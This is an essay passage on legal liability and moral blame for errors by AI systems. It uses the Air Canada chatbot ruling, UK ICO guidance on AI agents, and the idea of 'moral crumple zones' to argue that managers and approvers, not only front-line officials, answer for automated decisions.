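Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved passengers, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. When he sued, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also holds organisations responsible for their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes an ICO director as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner.

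Liability is therefore easier to settle than blame. The agency owes the claimant her money whether or not anyone was careless, just as an employer may have to pay for its employees' mistakes. But dozens of people may each have had a small part in the error. Caputo warns that officials can use AI to avoid responsibility, for example by blaming a technical fault for what was a choice about whom to favour. If managers accepted more wrongful demands to catch more unpaid debts, that choice partly caused the claimant's £495 loss.

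The person most likely to be blamed may have the least control. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame when an automated system fails. The official who approved the claimant's ruling in 29 seconds is in that position. Her name is on the letter, but she could not have read the file. The manager who gave her 1,000 rulings a day should have to explain that decision to the claimant, and so should whoever approved the system without checking how it handled expenses.
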